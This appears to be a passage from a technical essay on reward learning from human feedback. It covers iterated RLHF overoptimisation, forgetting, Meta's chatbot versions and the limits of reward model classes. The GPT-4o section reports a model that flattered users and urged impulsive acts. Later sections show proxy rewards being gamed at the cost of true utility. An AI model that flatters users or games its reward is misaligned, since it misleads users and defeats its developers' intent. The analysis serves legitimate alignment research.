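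In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared pooled and latest-only data in a controlled experiment. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current model's answers, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model against it. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, labelled by a fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. The language model had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In the main comparison, they reset the language model to its original version at the start of every round.

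They tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. One used only the latest round, another pooled all the rounds so far, and the third sampled from all the rounds so far but took no more data than a single round contains. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others.

In the first round, strong optimisation eventually pushed the gold score below zero. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive with all three kinds of data, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the one in the first round, so it did better because its comparisons covered what an optimised model writes. Fresh data were much more useful than the same amount of data from the original model.

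Pooling data across rounds gave the best results, especially at moderate levels of optimisation. The small mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that the latest-only reward model did worse than the pooled one mainly because it had less training data. This is only weak evidence of recency overfitting. The experiment couldn't show any benefit from forgetting old data, since the gold model's preferences never changed. With r = 0, the window formula puts no upper limit on the window, and the best choice is to keep all the data.

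Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all the rounds instead of pooling the data. Averaging the models' scores or parameters was generally no better than using the latest reward model. But when the reward models had 160 million parameters, by the fourth round using either their average score or their lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data. Most methods improved more slowly after three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after four.

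Fresh comparisons couldn't always repair a language model damaged by over-optimisation. When each round started from the previous round's model instead of the original, the damage carried over. The average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had new data. A developer who retrains repeatedly may therefore need to return to an earlier version of the model as well as collect new feedback.

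### Losing old skills

*Llama 2* also reports a failure caused by training on only the latest samples. Meta trained each of the first three human-feedback versions on answers selected by best-of-n sampling. For the third version, these answers came only from the second. The third version improved overall but got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The paper reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

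This was forgetting, not overfitting to recent human data. The samples were the model's own answers, selected by the reward model, and the reward model was trained on human comparisons from many batches. A model trained on too few poems in one round can lose the ability to rhyme even if the reward model still gives rhymes higher scores. One way to check is to score poems from both versions with the reward model. If the older version's poems score higher, the reward model still rewards rhyme and the chat model has lost the skill. If the newer version's poems score higher, the error is in what the reward model learned from the human comparisons.

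Fresh answers alone don't prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that language models forgot less when they trained on answers generated by their current version, and that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to reduce forgetting. Training only on the initial model's answers led to severe forgetting. But the third version of Llama 2's chat model trained on fairly fresh answers and still lost some skills. It probably also needed examples of the skills that the latest batch covered poorly.

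A model can lose the ability to solve a problem within a single training run, even when the set of problems doesn't change. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies this for problems whose answers a program can check, so human feedback plays no part. Developers therefore can't assume that the newest human data caused it when a new version of a model gets worse at something. Existing replay methods, which train again on past data, choose what to repeat by whether the model succeeded, how hard the problem is or how old the data are. The paper argues that none of them prioritizes problems the model used to solve and no longer can.

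### Good scores on user traffic only

The most detailed case from 2026 is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many people used the chatbots (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). For each new version, the team rebuilt part of the training data from the latest user conversations. After the public launch, they compared each new model with the previous one in week-long trials, and seven of the eight new models improved engagement.

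Version 12 was the main setback. The reward model scored this version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. In the trial with real users, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model and had moved into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a warning, and they aim for about 60%. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, which followed these rules. The thresholds are plausible but rest on a single clear failure.

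This case comes closest to the one that Bobu and colleagues feared, because the training data included a recent batch of human behaviour. But it doesn't show that recency was the cause, because the two win rates compare sources of prompts rather than periods of time. Testing version 12 on user prompts from six months earlier would have helped. A low win rate would suggest overfitting to recent conversations, while a high one would suggest overfitting to user traffic in general. On the published evidence, the failure looks more like over-optimisation against a reward model that was reliable on too narrow a range of prompts.

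### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

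OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and "fresher data". One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

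A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores half a point lower than an honest one on the primary signal but one point higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when w > 0.5 × (1 − w), or w > 1/3. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 is therefore enough to move the flattering answer ahead of the honest one.

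"Short-term feedback" is easy to confuse with recent data. It describes how soon after reading an answer people judge it, not how long ago they did so. Three-year-old thumbs ratings would have the same tendency to reward flattery. In the earlier formula, this kind of error adds a constant:

squared error ≈ 0.25/n + (rn/2)² + b²

where b is how far the signal is off on average. If thumbs ratings overstate people's considered approval of an agreeable answer by 10 percentage points, the typical error stays above 10 points for every n. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so random noise from too few ratings was probably a minor problem.

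The problem behind the rollback was therefore mainly a biased signal. Overfitting to recent data is still possible, since fresher data were among the changes and OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed. But neither account describes a model that learned from too small a recent sample, and the thumbs ratings explain why the model became more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this reading by showing theoretically that training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. If 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 50% of its highest-scoring answers do, stronger optimisation will increase the share of answers that flatter.

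OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but such trials measure success partly by thumbs ratings and immediate preferences, so they can share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Holding back some of the ratings for testing would not have helped, because it guards against noise, not against a bias that all the ratings share.

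Nie and colleagues used similar signals more cautiously. They found user behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering and kept comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. But trained annotators also judge an answer soon after reading it, so their comparisons can miss consequences that appear later.

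OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly argues that, in training on human feedback generally, judgements made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of an answer come later. For example, someone might give a thumbs-up to advice to confront her manager, follow it, and then rate it badly a month later. The second rating deserves more weight because she now knows how the advice turned out. A thumbs-up from another user on the day of her second rating is just as recent but lacks that information.

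## Can any finite class cover what people might want?

Choosing the right amount of past data doesn't help a learner whose class contains no good reward function. Bobu and colleagues noted in 2020 that even a complex model isn't guaranteed to include everything a person might want. Whether a finite class can come close enough depends on what the class has a finite number of.

A finite class of hypotheses, such as the robot arm's 19 weightings, can't match every wish exactly, because someone may want a weight that falls between two of the available ones. Every reward model that runs on a computer has this limit, since a finite memory has only finitely many settings. A finite class can still come close to every wish in a large family.

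Weighted sums of finitely many features can give infinitely many reward functions, because the weights can take any real value, but the class may still not include a simple preference. If height is the only feature, a weighted sum can express "higher is better" or "lower is better", but not "about 30 centimetres above the table". A neural network that takes height as input can express that preference.

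The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a class can express. A reward model that scores a position x as sin(wx) has only one parameter, w. Yet for any number of the positions 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, an engineer can find a value of w that makes the score positive at whichever positions they pick and negative at the others. But w needs about one more digit for each extra position. If the computer stores w in 32 bits, the class contains at most 4.3 billion different reward functions.

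A reward model's inputs are the measurements it receives. A short list of inputs is enough if it includes every relevant fact, but no function of the inputs can recover a fact they leave out.

### Covering a smooth family of rewards

A finite set of reward functions covers a family to within a tolerance e if, for every reward in the family, some member of the set differs from it by at most e everywhere. The size of the smallest such set is the family's covering number.

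This kind of closeness protects against optimisation. Suppose the learned reward is within 0.1 of the true one for every path the planner could choose, and the best path is truly worth 0.9. The learned reward gives that path at least 0.8, so the path the planner chooses also scores at least 0.8 and is truly worth at least 0.7. In general, if the learned reward is within e of the true one on every path, the loss is at most 2e. The reward in the earlier example lacked this protection because it was wrong about one path in 1,000.

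To see how large a cover has to be, start with a single input x between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward also lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than x does. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant 1. Cut the range of x into ten pieces of length 0.1, and describe the reward by its value in the middle of each piece, rounded to the nearest tenth. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05, and moving from the middle of a piece to its edge adds at most another 0.05, so the description is within 0.1 everywhere. The first piece has 11 possible values. Each later piece can only be one step higher, one step lower or the same as its neighbour. That makes

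11 × 3⁹ = 216,513

descriptions, which together cover the whole infinite family.

If the reward has d inputs and changes by no more than the largest change in any one of them, the same construction divides the space into (1/e)^d cells, each with about three options. The logarithm of the number of descriptions then grows roughly as (1/e)^d. For e = 0.1, this logarithm is about 100 with two inputs and about 10¹⁰ with ten.

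A cleverer construction can't avoid exponential growth. Take a reward of 0.5 everywhere and cut the range of each of the d inputs into four, which gives 4^d cells. In the middle of each cell, add a bump that raises or lowers the reward by 0.125. Each bump can go up or down independently, so there are 2^(4^d) possible rewards. Any two of them are 0.25 apart at the centre of a cell where they differ, so no single function can be within 0.1 of both. The cover therefore needs at least 2^(4^d) members, which is 65,536 for two inputs and 2^1,048,576 for ten.

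The need for data grows just as fast. With an error margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, the earlier formula for finite classes gives about 23,000 comparisons for the two-input cover and 2.2 trillion for the ten-input one. At twenty seconds each, 2.2 trillion comparisons would take 1.4 million years. The formula gives only a sufficient number of comparisons, but we can use the bumps to calculate a minimum. A comparison has two possible answers, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ rewards. Finding the right pattern of bumps with ten inputs therefore takes at least a million comparisons, or about 5,800 hours of the woman's time.

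These totals assume that the engineer knows only that the reward is smooth. If the reward is also an average of ten functions, one for each input, then covering each function takes 216,513 descriptions. The logarithm of the number of combinations for all ten is about 123 instead of 10¹⁰, and about 25,000 comparisons are enough. But if the woman minds a low arm only when it is close to her, no such average fits, because her wish depends on height and distance together.

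### A good network exists, but will the data find it?

The universal approximation theorem shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous reward function on a bounded region of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is wide enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, and it doesn't give the number of comparisons this would take.

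Suppose the woman faces a million equally common kinds of choice in her kitchen, and her answer to one kind says nothing about her answer to any other. A large network can store all million answers, but after 5,300 comparisons the learner has seen at most 0.53% of the kinds. It can only guess at the rest, so it will get about 49.7% of new comparisons wrong.

With enough data, some learning methods approach the lowest possible error on every source of independent examples, but Devroye's slow-rate theorem shows that no method can do so at a guaranteed speed. For any learning method and any sequence of error rates that falls towards zero, however slowly, from a low enough starting value, there is a source of data with noise-free answers that keeps the method's average error above that sequence at every sample size.

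The theorem applies to every possible source, including ones much stranger than a person, but people's wishes usually have some structure. Someone who wants the cup away from her laptop probably wants it away from her phone too. A learner with a rich class needs a bias toward the right kind of structure to learn such wishes from a realistic amount of data.

### Facts that the inputs leave out

Suppose the reward model receives the arm's height but not whether a child is in the kitchen. The woman prefers a low path when the kitchen is empty and a high one when a child is there. If a child is there 30% of the time, any reward function that depends only on height will get at least 30% of these comparisons wrong. Collecting more comparisons would measure that 30% more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

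*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed rewards into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance, so a learner with the right features can always fix it by changing the weights. A reward with the wrong ontology uses different aims to stand for the same concept, as when a robot measures speed although the person cares about spills. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area, such as closeness to people on only one side of the table. Fixing either of the last two often requires new measurements.

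An omission can do much more harm once a system optimises the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes trade off against each other. In one example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

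Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2, the other two attributes start at 6.8, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards the rewarded attributes, the totals change like this:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

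Optimisation helps at first because too few resources initially go to revenue and engagement. It later does harm because the reward doesn't include diversity or well-being. As long as either is above zero, the system can reduce it a little and use the resources to raise the reward.

Here the damage stops when the omitted attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The proof assumes that the person always wants more of every attribute, that raising one uses up resources that others need, and that the robot optimises its reward to the limit. It also assumes that extreme trade-offs become either impossible or very bad for the person, as they do, for example, when each attribute has diminishing benefits. Omitting an attribute may therefore do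 no harm if it doesn't compete with the listed ones, or if the robot stops optimising early.

One of their two proposed remedies is to keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes, and it can also block improvement. In the table's starting position, revenue and engagement can rise only if something else falls.

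The other remedy is to let the person change the reward regularly. She rewards the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, and replaces them when others come to matter more. This guarantees improvement only if the robot acts slowly relative to how often she revises the reward, and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and in the worst case her best option would be to switch it off immediately.

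Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in their model, if benefits diminish and costs rise smoothly. At each step, the person rewards only the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resources, while the robot holds the others constant. In the example, she could begin with revenue and diversity. Their squares add up to 50, so the robot moves both to 5. She then rewards engagement and well-being, which the robot also moves to 5, and utility reaches 20. Rewarding two attributes at a time is enough here because she can change which two she rewards. But she has to know all four attributes and how much she currently values each, so the model doesn't show that a learner could work out the right changes from her behaviour.

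### Wishes that a single score can't express

Even with every relevant input, a reward model can be unable to represent some preferences because of its form. For example, no set of scores can reproduce a cyclic preference. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

A general preference model avoids this by scoring pairs instead of single items. One version gives each item two numbers, a₁ and a₂ for A and b₁ and b₂ for B, and predicts

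P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)))

If the three items are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the inner bracket is 0.87 and the model predicts 70% for each pair in the cycle.

This class is richer in a way that no larger scoring network could match, but it makes planning harder. When each item has a single score, the planner picks the item with the highest score. In a cycle of three items, each one loses to another, so none is best. The planner could pick each item a third of the time, so that no fixed choice beats its choice more than half the time, but a person who wants a predictable robot may not accept that.

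Cycles can also arise when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the items A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A chatbot's reward model can handle this by taking the user's identity as an input and scoring the items differently for each person. But a robot that has to choose one path across a shared kitchen can't satisfy all three. A larger model can predict the disagreement more accurately, but better predictions don't determine whose preference should count.

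Some apparent limits of a single score matter less in practice. For example, someone may refuse to accept any extra risk to a child, no matter how much time it would save. Taken literally, this requires an infinite weight on risk. But if the robot measures risk in steps of 0.001 and saving time is worth at most 1 point, any weight above 1,000 always gives the right answer.

### Why no learner can cover everything

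An engineer might avoid all these choices by including every hypothesis that a computer can express, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that this is impossible for a learner that is itself a computer program. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

No program can predict sequences of zeros and ones so that its forecasts eventually become correct for every sequence a computer can generate. For any predictor program, a second program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor's forecasts never settle on the right outcomes for that sequence.

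In the kitchen, this would be a person who works out each evening which of two routes the robot expects her to prefer, then prefers the other. The engineer could add this rule to the robot's class, but that would make a different robot, which a new contrarian could defeat in the same way.

An uncomputable predictor can cover every computable hypothesis by giving each one some prior weight and averaging their forecasts. On any sequence, the average does almost as well as a hypothesis with weight w. Its total loss is higher by at most −log₂ w, where the loss on each outcome is −log₂ of the probability assigned to it. For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits, the loss from giving 50% to 20 outcomes that the hypothesis predicted with certainty.

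No program can compute this average, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses without including some that never finish their calculations. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin therefore also allowed hypotheses whose calculations never finish. A computer can approximate the resulting probabilities of whole sequences from below, but Sterkenburg shows that it can't do the same for forecasts of the next outcome. Approximations of these forecasts converge eventually, but more computing may make them worse, and there is no way to tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop the computation at some point, and if a program decides when, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

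A related conflict affects the language in which a learner states its hypotheses. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study languages rich enough to include arithmetic. In an influential framework from 1982, every true statement of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would then also define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Mercier and colleagues weaken the framework by basing it on provability instead of truth. A formula can then define the probabilities, but a computer still can't calculate them.

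These results confirm the coverage part of the 2020 objection in its most general form, but they have little bearing on an ordinary kitchen because they concern every pattern a computer could produce over unlimited time. The woman isn't simulating the robot to contradict it, so a class that misses infinitely many computable preferences can still include one close to hers.

### None of the above

If no list can be complete, the learner can add a catch-all hypothesis that covers whatever the list leaves out. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the catch-all is that "some unknown disease" causes the patient's symptoms.

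Bayes' rule can't use a hypothesis that has no likelihood. *G.A. Barnard* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics, reprints a discussion among statisticians, first published in 1962, in which Leonard Savage suggested completing the list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard asked how probable heads would be on the toss of a penny if "something else" were true. Nobody can say, because "something else" includes pennies that always land heads and pennies that never do. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities are likely to be "particularly vague".

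In the example of the woman's push, the table hypothesis had a likelihood of 0.002 and the laptop hypothesis 0.00002. Give each of them a prior of 45% and the catch-all 10%. The result depends almost entirely on the likelihood that the engineer makes up for the catch-all:

| Likelihood of the push under the catch-all | Catch-all after one push | Table against laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 100 to 1 |
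| 0.01 | 52% | 100 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 100 to 1 |

The last column doesn't change because the catch-all's likelihood cancels when the learner compares two listed hypotheses. Dennis Lindley accepted this in the 1962 discussion. He took every such probability to mean "given that one of the listed hypotheses is true", and he would add a brilliant new hypothesis when someone thought of it. Barnard objected that probabilities that depend on different lists aren't comparable. For example, a robot's 99% confidence after considering two hypotheses isn't comparable to 99% confidence after considering ten billion.

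In "Scientific Inference" (1970), Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all and, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn, advised against giving it a numerical prior. They agree, and leave its likelihood indefinite too. Sterkenburg and de Heide reply that such purely symbolic terms are hard to calculate with, and that it is unclear how to understand them. A robot also has to decide whether to stop and ask, and with only a symbol it can't distinguish a 1% chance that its list is incomplete from a 98% chance.

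Situational confidence avoids this problem by using a narrower hypothesis, that the person pushes at random (β = 0), which gives every push a definite likelihood. But random pushing is only a stand-in for wanting something that isn't on the list, since a person with an unlisted wish usually pushes in a consistent direction. The random hypothesis can show that the list fits badly, but it can't predict the person's next push.

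### How much coverage a practical system needs

A practical system only needs a reward that is close enough to the person's own across the behaviour its planner can choose. How close depends on the stakes, and an error that is small relative to the largest possible reward can still be too big.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can earn a very large reward M by reaching a goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Each step spent in a state halfway to the goal has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of M/20. Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the goal once every 200 steps, for an average of about 5 points per step. The learned reward for staying in the halfway state is 50 points per step, so the agent stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step. The learned reward was wrong by only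 51 points on a scale of 1,000. The tolerance therefore has to be small compared with the 5 points per step that the agent can earn on average, not with the 1,000 it can earn in a single step.

The choice of inputs deserves the most care, because later learning can't make up for a missing one. But adding every available measurement creates another problem, because at a tolerance of 0.1, each additional input multiplies the number of cells by ten unless the engineer knows something about how the inputs combine. A camera image would show the child in the kitchen, but it would also contain millions of numbers that have nothing to do with her.

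Restricting the planner can greatly reduce the required coverage. If the robot may use only a fifth of the range of each of its ten inputs, the number of cells falls from 10¹⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By the finite-class formula, about 226,000 comparisons are then enough. That is still too many for one household, so the robot would also need features or some other structure. The restriction may rule out the path she would have liked best, but the robot can relax it one input at a time as she supplies comparisons from the new range.
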